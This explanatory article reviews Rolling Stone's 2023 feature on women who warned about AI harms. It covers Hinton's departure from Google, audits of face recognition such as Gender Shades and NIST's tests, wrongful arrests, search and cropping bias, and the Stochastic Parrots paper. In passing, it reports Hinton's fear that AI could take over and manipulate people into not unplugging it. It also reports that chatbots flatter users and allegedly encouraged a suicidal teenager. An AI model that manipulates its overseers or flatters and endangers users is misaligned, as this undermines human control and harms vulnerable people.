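# Rolling Stone's 2023 feature on the women who warned about AI before Geoffrey Hinton

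## What did the feature argue, and what prompted it?

Rolling Stone published Lorena O'Neil's feature *These Women Tried to Warn Us about AI* in August 2023. It is about researchers who had spent years documenting how artificial intelligence harms people. It appeared three months after Geoffrey Hinton, one of the best-known scientists in the field, left Google and began to warn that AI might escape human control. O'Neil argues that the risks of AI are clear today, but "the warning signs have been there all along". This account relies on published summaries of the article.

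O'Neil is a freelance journalist who, according to 1619 Education's *Lorena O'Neil*, writes features and investigations on culture, gender, inequity and politics. An unsigned summary, Best of AI's *These Women Warned Of AI's Dangers And Risks Long Before ChatGPT* (2023), names five women as her subjects. Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist who used to co-lead Google's Ethical AI team. Joy Buolamwini, also a computer scientist, is known for testing face-analysis software. Safiya Noble, a UCLA professor, wrote *Algorithms of Oppression*, a book about racism in search engines. Rumman Chowdhury is a data scientist, and Seeta Peña Gangadharan studies how data-driven technology affects marginalised communities.

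According to the same summary, the five women believe AI's problems are already here and are more pressing than the existential risks raised by so-called "AI Doomers". They want regulation, more transparency from the companies and a wider range of people building and governing AI. They also warn against relying too heavily on technical systems. Several have founded organisations to investigate how AI affects marginalised groups. An online catalogue's one-sentence summary of Rolling Stone's *These Women Tried to Warn Us about AI* adds the complaint that biased systems still run largely unchecked.

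Meredith Whittaker is often mentioned alongside the five women, but she is not one of them. She is president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, also once worked at Google, and took a leading part in the dispute that preceded the article. It is unclear from the summaries whether O'Neil quotes her elsewhere in the piece.

The dispute is about two kinds of danger. *Present harms* are the damage that AI systems already do, such as discrimination, wrongful arrest, surveillance and exploited labour. *Existential risk* is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Nearly everyone quoted below accepts that present harms exist, but they disagree about how much weight existential risk deserves in comparison, and about whose views deserve to be heard.

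### The pause letter and Hinton's departure

In March 2023 OpenAI announced GPT-4, a more powerful version of the technology behind its chatbot ChatGPT. Two weeks later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Elon Musk has backed, published an open letter. Its signers called on AI laboratories to stop training the most powerful systems for at least six months, citing "profound risks to society and humanity", as Korn reported in *Why the 'Godfather of AI' decided he had to 'blow the whistle'*. Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed. Hinton did not, reasoning that a halt in America would not bind China and that compliance would be very hard to verify.

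On 1 May the New York Times published an interview in which Hinton announced that he had left Google. He was 75 and had worked since 1972 on neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting connections between many simple units. Today's chatbots and image-recognition systems are neural networks. In 1986 he co-wrote the paper that popularised backpropagation, the standard procedure for training them. In 2012 he and two of his students won a major image-recognition contest with a network, AlexNet, which turned much of the field towards his approach. Google bought his company the next year for $44 million, according to Fortune (2023), and he worked there for a decade, becoming a vice president and engineering fellow. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, and journalists called him the "Godfather of AI".

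Hinton had helped to build the technology he was warning about and had been well paid for it, so reporters could hardly present him as an outsider with a grudge. But he acknowledged one of the limits of his authority when he told CNN that he was no expert on regulation, only a scientist who had "suddenly realized" that AI systems were overtaking people in intelligence.

One of Hinton's reasons for speaking when he did was his age, as Brown notes in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. The main one was that within the past year he had abandoned his long-held view that machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. He also wanted to talk about the dangers without having to consider the effect on Google. He added that he had not left to criticise the company, and the Daily Times reprinted his Twitter remark that it "has acted very responsibly".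 In the Times interview he described worries other than an AI takeover. Jobs could be lost, people might no longer be able to tell what is true, and it was hard to see how to stop "bad actors". He said that he regretted his life's work and consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it.

Hinton's praise for Google was bound to annoy anyone who thought the company had punished people for raising concerns. Whittaker objected within days, in a post that Thalen included among the early reactions in *Google's ex-AI chief praised for speaking out*. She wrote that she was not disputing that AI poses risks. She was annoyed because women, herself included, were the ones "who rang the AI alarm years ago", and they had suffered retaliation for it. The central idea of O'Neil's article was therefore circulating three months before Rolling Stone published it.

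### "Existentially serious"

On 2 May, Jake Tapper interviewed Hinton on CNN and brought up earlier whistleblowers, naming Gebru. Google had forced her out in December 2020 after a disagreement over a paper on the risks of large language models, MIT Technology Review (2020) reported. These models, which are the basis of ChatGPT, learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Tapper asked whether Hinton wished he had supported the whistleblowers more.

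According to CNN's transcript (2023), Hinton first corrected Tapper, who had referred to Gebru as a man. He then said that the whistleblowers had "rather different concerns from mine" and that it is "easier to voice concerns if you leave the company first". He added that their concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of AI systems surpassing human intelligence and taking over.

Hinton ranked the earlier concerns below another danger, without calling them mistaken or small. On the definition of existential risk given above, that ranking is close to a truism, since a biased hiring tool does not threaten the survival of the species. But Tapper had asked whether Hinton should have backed his colleagues, and Hinton compared the dangers and did not say yes or no.

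Hinton's remark about leaving first is harder to interpret. He may have been explaining his own silence or advising others. Either way, leaving was easier for a wealthy man at the end of his career than for researchers still building theirs.

Margaret Mitchell had helped lead Google's AI ethics team before Google forced her out too, in the aftermath of Gebru's exit. On 3 May she told the Associated Press that she was upset Hinton had not spoken up during his ten years in a position of power at Google, especially after Gebru's removal (O'Brien, *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*, 2023). She called it "a privilege" to be able to jump past the discrimination, hate language and nonconsensual pornography of women that were already happening "to worry about something farther off".

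Whittaker answered at greater length that week, in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*. She had challenged Google from inside the company. In 2017 she began organising against Project Maven, a contract to build machine-vision technology for American military drones. More than three thousand employees signed the petition she wrote, and Google later let the contract lapse. She was also a core organiser of the 2018 walkout, in which some 20,000 employees protested against the company's handling of sexual misconduct claims, among other grievances. She left in 2019. She says Google pushed her out, but the company says she chose to go.

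She called Hinton's interviews an "autumn-years redemption tour" by someone who "didn't really show up" when Gebru, Mitchell and others were taking risks much earlier in their careers. She said she had not seen him at a rally or heard from him when Google hired what she described as a union-busting firm. Warnings work only if the people who give them are safe, she said, so a senior figure who stays quiet while the company punishes a colleague is tacitly endorsing the punishment. She granted that speaking out is easier after leaving, if "personal ease is your metric", but doubted that it was more effective. Employees who stay can refuse together to do the work, which someone who has resigned can no longer do. The end of Google's part in Maven is some evidence for her view.

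Whittaker also found it stunning that anyone would say the harms that fall hardest on Black people, women, disabled people and precarious workers are not "existential". She took Hinton's remark to mean that those harms "aren't existential to me".

On 8 May, sixteen women and non-binary people working on technology and human rights, including Gebru and Noble, made the same point in Free Press' *Open letter to News Media and Policy Makers* (2023). They rejected the premise that "only wealthy white men" get to decide what counts as an existential threat. They wrote that the present risk is existential for a refugee who loses the right to asylum because of entrenched racism in border management, and for someone who loses access to vital financial services because of encoded bias. They asked journalists and policymakers to consult a wider range of experts.

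Hinton and his critics used the word "existential" in two senses. He meant a threat to humanity as a whole, and he told Tapper that even China and the United States might reach an agreement on AI takeover because, as with nuclear war, "we're all in the same boat". The signers of the letter meant a threat to the life or livelihood of particular people, and they complained that present harms do not fall on everyone alike. Both statements can be true, since an asylum seeker may lose everything because of a faulty system while humanity as a whole is unharmed. Calling that harm existential shows how grave it is for the person who suffers it, but it does not show that Hinton's danger is unreal or lesser. Nor was Hinton's ranking a reason to leave the asylum seeker's case until later.

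One part of Whittaker's reply does not address Hinton's argument. Asked whether AI might wipe out humanity, she said there was no evidence that large models have "the spark of consciousness", and that people can still unplug the servers. Hinton feared systems more intelligent than people and skilled at manipulating them, which need not be conscious. On 3 May he had told a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that machines unable to pull levers themselves "can certainly get us to pull levers", which implies that they could also persuade people not to unplug the servers.

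Hinton's change of mind explains why he did not warn in 2020 of an AI takeover, which he then believed was decades away, but not why he stayed silent about Gebru, since objecting to how Google had treated her required no view on superhuman machines.

### From May to August

Warnings of catastrophe increased during May. By 3 May the White House had summoned the chief executives of Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to meet Vice President Kamala Harris the next day, and European lawmakers were speeding up their negotiations on AI rules. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Critics of such warnings continued to publish over the summer. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical paper, cites pieces including "It's time to talk about the real AI risks" (June) and "The Illusion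 Of AI's Existential Risk" (July). O'Neil's article came out in August, when the debate was already well under way.

Three claims run together in that argument, and the evidence for one does little for the others.

One claim is that these women warned first. Whether they did depends on the dates and on what the warning was about. A post that Thalen quoted described Hinton's concerns as "the very same" ones over which Google had silenced Gebru and her team. Hinton described his concerns as rather different from theirs. If he is right, the women may have been first to warn of present harms without having anticipated his warning.

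Another is that *people in power ignored them*. Gebru's and Mitchell's removal from Google supports this, as does the open letter, whose signers wrote that they remained marginalised when officials consulted experts on technology. But in September 2023 Chowdhury spoke at the Senate's first AI Insight Forum, a closed meeting where 22 guests, including Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, addressed more than 60 senators. O'Neil (2023) opened *The AI Whisperer*, her Marie Claire profile of Chowdhury, with that scene and noted that Chowdhury had three minutes. The invitation doesn't show that Chowdhury had influence, and employers, reporters and lawmakers may each have treated the women differently.

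The last claim is that *their concerns are more urgent than Hinton's*. Dates and job losses can't settle this one. Mitchell argues from timing and certainty, because the harms she listed are happening now, while Hinton argues from how much there is to lose. Someone who accepts both arguments still has to decide which concerns legislators should address next. Some people refuse to choose, including Bengio, who signed the pause letter and had talked for years about biased data sets. He told O'Brien that both the short-term and long-term dangers "are very serious".

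## What had these researchers found in systems already in use?

The women in O'Neil's article had mostly studied products and public systems that people were already using. Buolamwini, Gebru and Chowdhury used *audits*, which are tests that measure a system's errors or effects group by group. Auditors are often outsiders who cannot see the code or the training data, so they feed the system inputs they choose and count the mistakes. The Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, notes that audits have become more popular but "remain poorly defined". Noble and Gangadharan used other methods, reading search results and interviewing people.

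### Gender Shades

The best-known of these audits concerns software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, wanted to test whether it worked equally well on everyone, so they first checked whether two existing test collections had suitable photographs. Lighter-skinned people made up 86.2% of one collection and 79.6% of the other, which the US government had released with geographical diversity in mind. Only 4.4% of the people in the government's collection were darker-skinned women, so a product could fail on many of them and still score well.

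They therefore built their own collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. The portraits were freely available, these parliaments had many women members, and the countries' populations tend towards opposite ends of the range of human skin colour. A dermatologist made the final judgement of each person's skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to assess skin cancer risk. Buolamwini and Gebru grouped types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker, which reduced the effect of misjudging a photograph by one step. They judged gender by names, titles and appearance, and used only "female" and "male" because the products offered no other labels.

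In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through gender classifiers sold by Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company. The error rates were as follows.

| Product | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

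The study's most quoted numbers are its highest error rates for darker-skinned women, 34.7%, and for lighter-skinned men, 0.8%. The first is from IBM's product and the second from Face++'s. But the gap within Face++ alone is almost the same, 34.5% against 0.8%, even though its overall accuracy was 90%.

IBM's results show how an average hides this. In 1,000 faces drawn in the same proportions as the parliamentarians, about 213 would be darker-skinned women, and IBM's product would misclassify 74 of them. It would also misclassify about 30 darker-skinned men, 17 lighter-skinned women and one lighter-skinned man. That makes roughly 121 errors, or 12.1%, and about three-fifths of them involve darker-skinned women, who are about a fifth of the group. The average also depends on who is in the test. If IBM's error rate for each group stayed the same but the faces came in the proportions of the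 government's older collection, the overall error would drop to about 5%.

Some of the African portraits were worse photographs, which might have explained the errors. To check, Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison using only the South African members of parliament, whose portraits were of consistently good quality and included both lighter and darker skin. Error rates for darker-skinned women were still between 23.8% and 36.0%, and Microsoft's product made mistakes only on darker-skinned women. This doesn't prove that skin colour itself was the cause. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that face shape or ways of presenting gender may also have mattered, if the companies had trained their products on too few examples of them.

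Buolamwini and Gebru tested only gender classification, in which software puts a face into one of two categories. They left for future work both detection, which finds a face in an image, and identification, which searches a database to find out whose face it is. Identification matters most to police, so nobody can infer from the study's figures how often police software picks out the wrong person. They cited Klare and colleagues (2012), who had found that recognition systems were less accurate for women, Black people and young adults. They also warned that "someone could be wrongfully accused of a crime" after a confident but mistaken match from security video. They published that warning in February 2018, before the first such arrests to become widely known, which came in 2019 and 2020.

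### How the companies responded

In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini checked whether publishing the results had made any difference. They retested the three products on the same portraits and added two that the first audit had left out, from Amazon and Kairos. All three original companies had released updates within seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, though IBM's was still about 17%. Amazon's product misclassified 31.37% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's 22.50%, although their overall error rates were only 8.66% and 6.60%.

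Naming a company seems to have pushed it to fix its product. The evidence is good but not conclusive, because nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos on these portraits before, and they may have been improving too. A company that knows which photographs the auditors use can also do better on those than on faces in general.

Amazon disputed the findings, saying that gender classification is a different task from identification, that Raji and Buolamwini had tested an outdated version, and that its own tests of a newer one had found no such gap. The two tasks are different, and *Gender Shades* makes the same distinction. Buolamwini answered that if a company's software is biased in one task involving faces, its other face products are unlikely to be free of bias. In spring 2019, dozens of AI researchers, including Bengio, backed her in an open letter that asked Amazon to stop selling the product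 to police.

In June 2020 IBM gave up general-purpose facial recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales of the technology to American police. The mass protests against police violence that followed George Floyd's murder a few weeks earlier probably influenced these decisions at least as much as the audits did. In 2022 Microsoft said it would withdraw gender classification.

### Does identification show the same pattern?

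The best evidence on identification comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement laboratory. In December 2019 it published results for 189 algorithms from 99 developers. It tested them on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images came from the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI.

NIST distinguishes *false negatives*, in which the software fails to match two photographs of the same person, from *false positives*, in which it matches photographs of two different people. It found that false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by less than a factor of three. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, false negatives depend heavily on the quality of the photograph, including whether the lighting suits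 dark skin. False positive rates vary between groups even when the photographs are excellent, and one possible reason is that developers trained the algorithm on too few faces from a group.

Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics* quotes Buolamwini calling the study "a comprehensive rebuttal" of researchers and vendors who said that bias was not a problem or that they had overcome it. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* interpreted the results differently. It pointed out that NIST tests any algorithm a developer submits, including early ones, and that the weaker ones are less likely to reach customers. It also described modern facial recognition as highly accurate overall.

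Both of the trade body's points are reasonable. A hundredfold difference between two tiny error rates may hardly matter when a phone checks whether a face is its owner's, but it matters much more when police search a large database for a face, because every stranger in it is another chance of a false match.

In *Face Recognition*, NIST's Patrick Grother (2026) imagines a database of 20,000 people from one group and 80,000 from another. Two different people falsely match once in 100,000 comparisons in the first group and once in 10 million in the second. Nobody falsely matches across the groups. Searching for someone who is not in the database produces an average of 20,000 ÷ 100,000 = 0.2 false matches if that person is from the first group, and 80,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.008 if they are from the second. Running 1,000 such searches for each group would produce an average of 200 false matches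 for the first and 8 for the second, even though the first makes up only a fifth of the database. NIST cautions that some search algorithms do not work as a series of one-to-one comparisons, so testers have to measure those algorithms directly.

Measured results can be just as uneven. In one example Grother presented in June 2026, about 1 in 16 searches for East Asian women produced a false positive, against about 1 in 1,300 for East European men. He also reported that the technology had improved greatly. A leading algorithm will now find the right person in a database of millions if the person is in it and the photographs are recent and clear enough. NIST still finds that false match rates depend on demographic group for most of the algorithms it receives, although the differences are much smaller in some products than in others.

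### Wrongful arrests

Police often use face recognition in a way that makes the human reviewer as important as the algorithm. An investigator can set the software to return a fixed number of candidates, say eight, however weak the resemblance. If the culprit is not in the database, all eight are innocent. As Grother puts it, the algorithm's false alarm rate in that situation is 100%, and only the officer who reviews the list can prevent a mistake. Comparing strangers' faces is hard, and people do it worse when tired, rushed or untrained.

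The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counted at least nine wrongful arrests involving face recognition in the United States as of March 2026, mostly of Black people. One of those arrested, Christopher Gatlin, spent 17 months in jail after police identified him from a grainy photograph. In June 2026, CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* put the total at over a dozen. These are minimum figures, since many cases become public only when somebody sues. No one can calculate an error rate from them, because no one knows how many searches American police run or how many lead to a correct arrest.

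Dillon, the man in CBS's report, told police that he had been more than 300 miles from Jacksonville Beach when someone tried to lure a child from a McDonald's there. They arrested him anyway because of a match, and he was later cleared. Angela Lipps was babysitting four young children in Tennessee in July 2025 when US Marshals arrested her at gunpoint. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that she spent about six months in jail and is now suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million. In both cases, ordinary police work, such as checking where the suspect had been, might have exposed the error.

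The high share of Black victims may reflect whom police search for and whose photographs are in the database, as well as the algorithms' error rates, because all three affect the number of false matches. Buolamwini and Gebru cited a 2016 investigation by Clare Garvie and colleagues, who found that American police were more likely to stop African Americans and to run face searches on them. An algorithm with identical error rates for every group would still produce more false matches for a group that police searched for more often.

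Courts and regulators have begun to restrict the use of facial recognition matches. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years, after staff had confronted and expelled customers the system had wrongly flagged as shoplifters. Detroit's police agreed in 2024 not to arrest anyone based on a match alone, as part of a settlement with Robert Williams, a Black man they had wrongly arrested in 2020.

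In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky went further, holding that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The plaintiff, Alain Vizcay Osorio, had gone to jail over a fraudulent cheque, and prosecutors dropped the charges once he showed he had not been at the bank. The ruling lets his lawsuit continue but does not decide whether the detective is liable. According to his complaint, a face recognition match was already just a lead under the police department's own policy and could not establish identity, so a written rule may not be enough to prevent wrongful arrests.

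### Noble's study of search results

Noble studied what people learn about a group from a search engine. In *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018), she describes typing phrases about identity into Google over several years and saving the results. In 2011, a search for "black girls" returned pornography at the top of the first page. When she began typing a question about why Black women are "so", Google suggested words such as "angry" and "loud".

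Google usually defended its results by saying that they reflect what is on the web and what people look for. Noble argued that this left out the business behind them. Google earns its money from advertising, and companies work hard to rank highly for profitable phrases. The pornography industry had the resources to do this and Black girls did not, so the industry ended up defining Black girls to anyone who searched for them. Many users also take a high ranking as a sign that a page is trustworthy.

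Noble's examples show that Google returned these results, but not how often other people saw them, since results vary with time, place and user. She chose search phrases that were revealing, so they are not a representative sample of all searches. Her account of the causes is partly inference, because Google keeps its ranking methods secret. By 2012 pornography no longer dominated the results for "black girls", though Noble still found it in searches for Latina and Asian girls. In 2020 reporters at The Markup, a news site, found that Google's tool for advertisers still suggested mostly pornographic keywords for all three groups, and no keywords at all for "white girls". This finding fits Noble's argument that advertising was part of the problem. Google then blocked the suggestions.

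### Twitter's cropping tool

Chowdhury's team audited its own employer, Twitter. The company used to crop large photographs automatically, with a model that predicted where people would look first. In 2020 users posted pictures containing a Black face and a white face, and complained that the preview kept showing the white one. Twitter hired Chowdhury a few months later to lead its machine-learning ethics team.

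The team paired photographs of celebrities from different groups and recorded which face the model chose. In May 2021 it reported a 4% departure from choosing each group equally often in favour of white people over Black people, and an 8% departure in favour of women over men. The gap was 7% between white and Black women and 2% between white and Black men. These gaps were far smaller than those in *Gender Shades*, and smaller than the users' most striking examples had suggested. The team also looked for signs that the model tended to crop women's pictures to their bodies, and found few.

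Chowdhury concluded that people should decide for themselves how to crop a picture, and Twitter began showing whole photographs in its mobile apps. A more balanced cropping tool would still have given users no say in how the site presented them. That summer Twitter paid outsiders to look for further bias, and the winner showed that the model was biased toward faces that were younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. Such openness depended on the company's goodwill, and in November 2022 Twitter's new owner, Elon Musk, dismissed most of the team.

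### People who cannot refuse

Unlike Twitter users who disliked the cropping, the people Gangadharan studied could not go elsewhere. With Tawana Petty, Virginia Eubanks and others, she ran Our Data Bodies, a project that interviewed residents of poor and heavily policed neighbourhoods in Charlotte, Detroit and Los Angeles about the information institutions collect on them.

The interviewees described repeatedly handing over personal details to get housing, benefits or work. They seldom knew who would see the information, and an old conviction, debt or eviction could count against them years later. Refusing to answer meant going without help. An audit of error rates would miss much of this, because an accurate record can still keep someone from getting housing.

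The interviews cannot show how common such experiences are, and the researchers usually could not check what part a particular database played in a decision. Unlike *Gender Shades*, the project had no single vendor to name. In 2018 it instead published the *Digital Defense Playbook*, a set of exercises that community groups can use to work out who holds their data and how to challenge it.

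## What did the 2021 language-model paper warn of, and how has it held up?

The paper behind Gebru's exit from Google was about language models, which few people outside the field had heard of at the time. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether they could be too big. Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, where her co-author Angelina McMillan-Major was her doctoral student. The fourth author was Mitchell, who signed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". The four drew on other researchers' findings, without running experiments of their own, to argue that the field should weigh the costs of larger models before building them.

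Language models were growing fast. Engineers measure a model's size in parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. BERT, a Google model that many researchers used, had 340 million parameters in 2019, and Google trained it on 16 gigabytes of text. By early 2021 Google had built Switch-C, which had nearly 1.6 trillion parameters and was trained on 745 gigabytes of text.

In the interview *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), Bender recalled that in late 2020 people mainly used language models inside larger systems, for instance to choose the likeliest wording in automatic transcription. Most of these models did not write anything for the public, and she and her co-authors thought they were "on thin ice" in discussing machines that generate text. ChatGPT came out twenty months after their paper.

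### Gebru's exit from Google

The authors had submitted the paper to an academic conference. Gebru told MIT Technology Review that, a week before Thanksgiving 2020, Google Research vice president Megan Kacholia ordered her to withdraw it. Gebru spent the holiday writing a six-page response to whatever criticism she could gather, and asked for a conversation "rather than just further orders". Kacholia replied by asking her to confirm that she had either withdrawn the paper or removed the Google authors' names.

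Gebru would do neither without an explanation. She set conditions, including that Google tell her who had reviewed the paper and what they had said. If Google refused, she wrote, she would agree on a date to leave after a transition. On 2 December Google told her it was accepting her resignation, effective immediately. It also objected to an email she had sent to an internal group for women, saying it was inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. Gebru says that Google fired her and that she found out from the people who reported to her. "Fired" seems the more accurate word, because Google rejected her conditions and chose the date itself.

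Jeff Dean, the head of Google Research, gave staff a different account of the review. He said that the authors had shared the paper a day before the deadline, when Google required two weeks, and that it ignored too much relevant research, such as work on making large models more efficient and less biased. Gebru answered that the paper had 128 citations and that she had sought comments from people who build these models and from people likely to disagree. She objected most to a procedure that let colleagues she could not identify stop publication. By 15 December more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition against her dismissal, calling it "unprecedented research censorship". The published paper lists four authors, although other Google employees had worked on it.

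Dean could have been right about the literature even if Google treated Gebru badly, and on energy he had a point.

### Energy and money

Bender and colleagues took their main figures from Emma Strubell and colleagues, who had estimated that an automated search for a better translation model emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against about 5 tonnes a year for the average person. Strubell's group also calculated that such a search cost around $150,000 in computing for each gain of 0.1 on BLEU, a standard score of translation quality. Costs like that shut out poorer researchers and the languages they work on. The environmental damage falls largely on people who gain little from the models. Bender and colleagues asked whether it was fair for residents of the Maldives, or people in Sudan hit by floods, to suffer the environmental effects of ever larger English models when nobody was building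 comparable ones for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic.

The 284-tonne estimate was much too high. In April 2021 David Patterson and colleagues at Google, including Dean, calculated that the search had emitted about 3.2 tonnes, because Google had run it on efficient hardware and small trial models. That correction appeared a month after the paper, so Gebru and her co-authors could hardly have included it.

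Total electricity consumption has risen, as the researchers feared. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of all electricity, and projected that they would use about 945 by 2030. Most of the electricity used in 2024 went to ordinary computing, but the agency expected AI to drive much of the growth.

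Bender and colleagues also expected that running models could eventually use far more energy than training them. Google reported in August 2025 that a median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used only 0.24 watt-hours. ChatGPT was receiving about 2.5 billion prompts a day that summer. At Google's median, those prompts would have used 600 megawatt-hours a day, and in just over two days would have matched the 1,287 megawatt-hours that Patterson's group estimated for training GPT-3, the model from which OpenAI developed ChatGPT. The comparison is rough, and a median for short text prompts is a poor guide to the energy used by agents that work for hours. The efficiency gains that Dean mentioned were real, but total energy use still rose.

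Data centres account for roughly half a percent of emissions from burning fuel, on the agency's figures, so AI's share in the flooding of the Maldives is very small. The harm to people living near data centres is easier to trace. In Memphis, Elon Musk's company xAI ran dozens of gas turbines for its data centre before it had air-pollution permits for them, close to historically Black neighbourhoods whose residents already complained of bad air. The complaint about languages has weakened, since chatbots now answer in many languages that had almost no such technology in 2021, though usually less well than in English. Gebru has not softened her criticism. In November 2026 she discussed the environmental toll of data centres with Duran (2026) in *The real danger of AI*, and according to its introduction she thinks they "aren't really necessary".

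### Whose views the training text contains

Bender and colleagues argued that each stage of collecting training text leaves some people out, even when the collection covers most of the web. Younger people and people in rich countries are online more. OpenAI had gathered the training text for GPT-2 by following links from Reddit, where 67% of American users were men and 64% were under 30. Surveys had found that only 8.8% to 15% of Wikipedia's editors were women or girls. Harassment drives some people off the large sites, and web crawlers are less likely to find the small ones they move to.

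Then the engineers filter what is left. For one widely used collection, they discarded every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them related to sex. This removes pornography, but also pages where gay and transgender people write about themselves. A model trained on the remaining pages picks up their slurs and stereotypes, people publish what the model writes, and later models train on that text.

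Gebru repeated the point in August 2026, in Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026), where she called even Wikipedia "overwhelmingly Western and male".

Tests of more recent models support much of this. Developers now train chatbots to avoid openly prejudiced answers, and the chatbots mostly do so when questioned directly. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025), Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues used a less direct method that psychologists had devised for people. They had eight such models pair names or groups with words, and found widespread stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (2025), Douglas Guilbeault and colleagues had ChatGPT write and grade CVs. ChatGPT made the women younger and less experienced, and gave older men better marks.

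But the bias does not always run in the direction the paper would suggest. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) gave models realistic hiring tasks and found that the models favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men, with differences of up to 12% in interview rates. Training text alone can't easily explain that, and the likelier cause is the later training that developers add, which may overcorrect. All three studies used models that companies have since replaced, so they show that bias outlasted the first efforts to remove it, but they don't measure how much remains in the models of late 2026.

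A related fear has not held up well. Bender and colleagues thought even large companies could not afford to retrain models often enough to keep up with changes in language, so the models would preserve attitudes that movements such as Black Lives Matter had already shifted. Companies now release new models every few months, and many chatbots can search the web.

### Data sets too large to document

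Developers can't correct for what is in a data set without knowing what it contains. Bender and colleagues used the term *documentation debt* for the problem developers face when they collect text without keeping records and end up with too much to describe afterwards. Their example was GPT-2. Other researchers found only later that its training text included 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites and 63,000 from banned Reddit forums. Bender and colleagues proposed budgeting for documentation from the start and collecting only as much text as that budget could cover.

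Developers did not follow this advice. Meta trained its Llama 3 models in 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, roughly fifty times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-3. The clearest example of the danger of undocumented data involved images. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public collection of links to billions of images that developers had already used to train image generators.

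Disclosure has worsened by one measure. On the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly scorecard compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, large developers averaged 58 out of 100 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025, with training data among the weakest areas. The researchers also made the criteria stricter, which accounts for some of the drop. Since August 2025, European law has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, which is much less than the paper recommended.

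Secrecy is also an obstacle, and perhaps a bigger one than size. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, publishes the trillions of tokens used to train its OLMo models, along with a tool that finds passages in the training text that match a model's output. Companies that keep their data secret do so partly to protect themselves from competitors and copyright suits, and they would still have those motives if their data sets were smaller.

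### Fluent text and misplaced trust

Bender and colleagues argued that readers automatically imagine somebody who meant the words, because human conversation depends on guessing what the other person believes and intends. Readers do the same with fluent machine text, although nobody meant it or is accountable for its truth. The researchers cited a 2017 case in which Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". The translation was short and read naturally, so nothing in it hinted at a mistake. They also expected extremists to use language models to fill message boards with apparent supporters.

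In 2021 the authors worried that readers would mistake machine text for a person's. The danger was real, but it has largely taken another form, in which users know they are talking to software and trust it anyway. In the interview, Bender noted that companies now encourage people to consult the machines as sources of information. Lawyers are supposed to check their citations, yet by the end of 2025 the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had catalogued more than 500 court cases involving material that AI had invented, much of it non-existent precedents. That year, in a study led by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged some 3,000 chatbot answers about the news and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them.

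People also trust a chatbot more when it flatters them. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that eleven models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In their experiments, participants who received flattering answers about a quarrel trusted the model more, became more convinced that they were right, and were less willing to make up.

The most serious allegations concern people in distress. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denies responsibility. That October the company estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The estimate doesn't measure how many of them ChatGPT harmed or helped.

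### Do the models handle meaning?

In the bolder claim behind the title's metaphor, Bender and colleagues described a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training text, guided by probability but "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". *Stochastic* means governed by chance.

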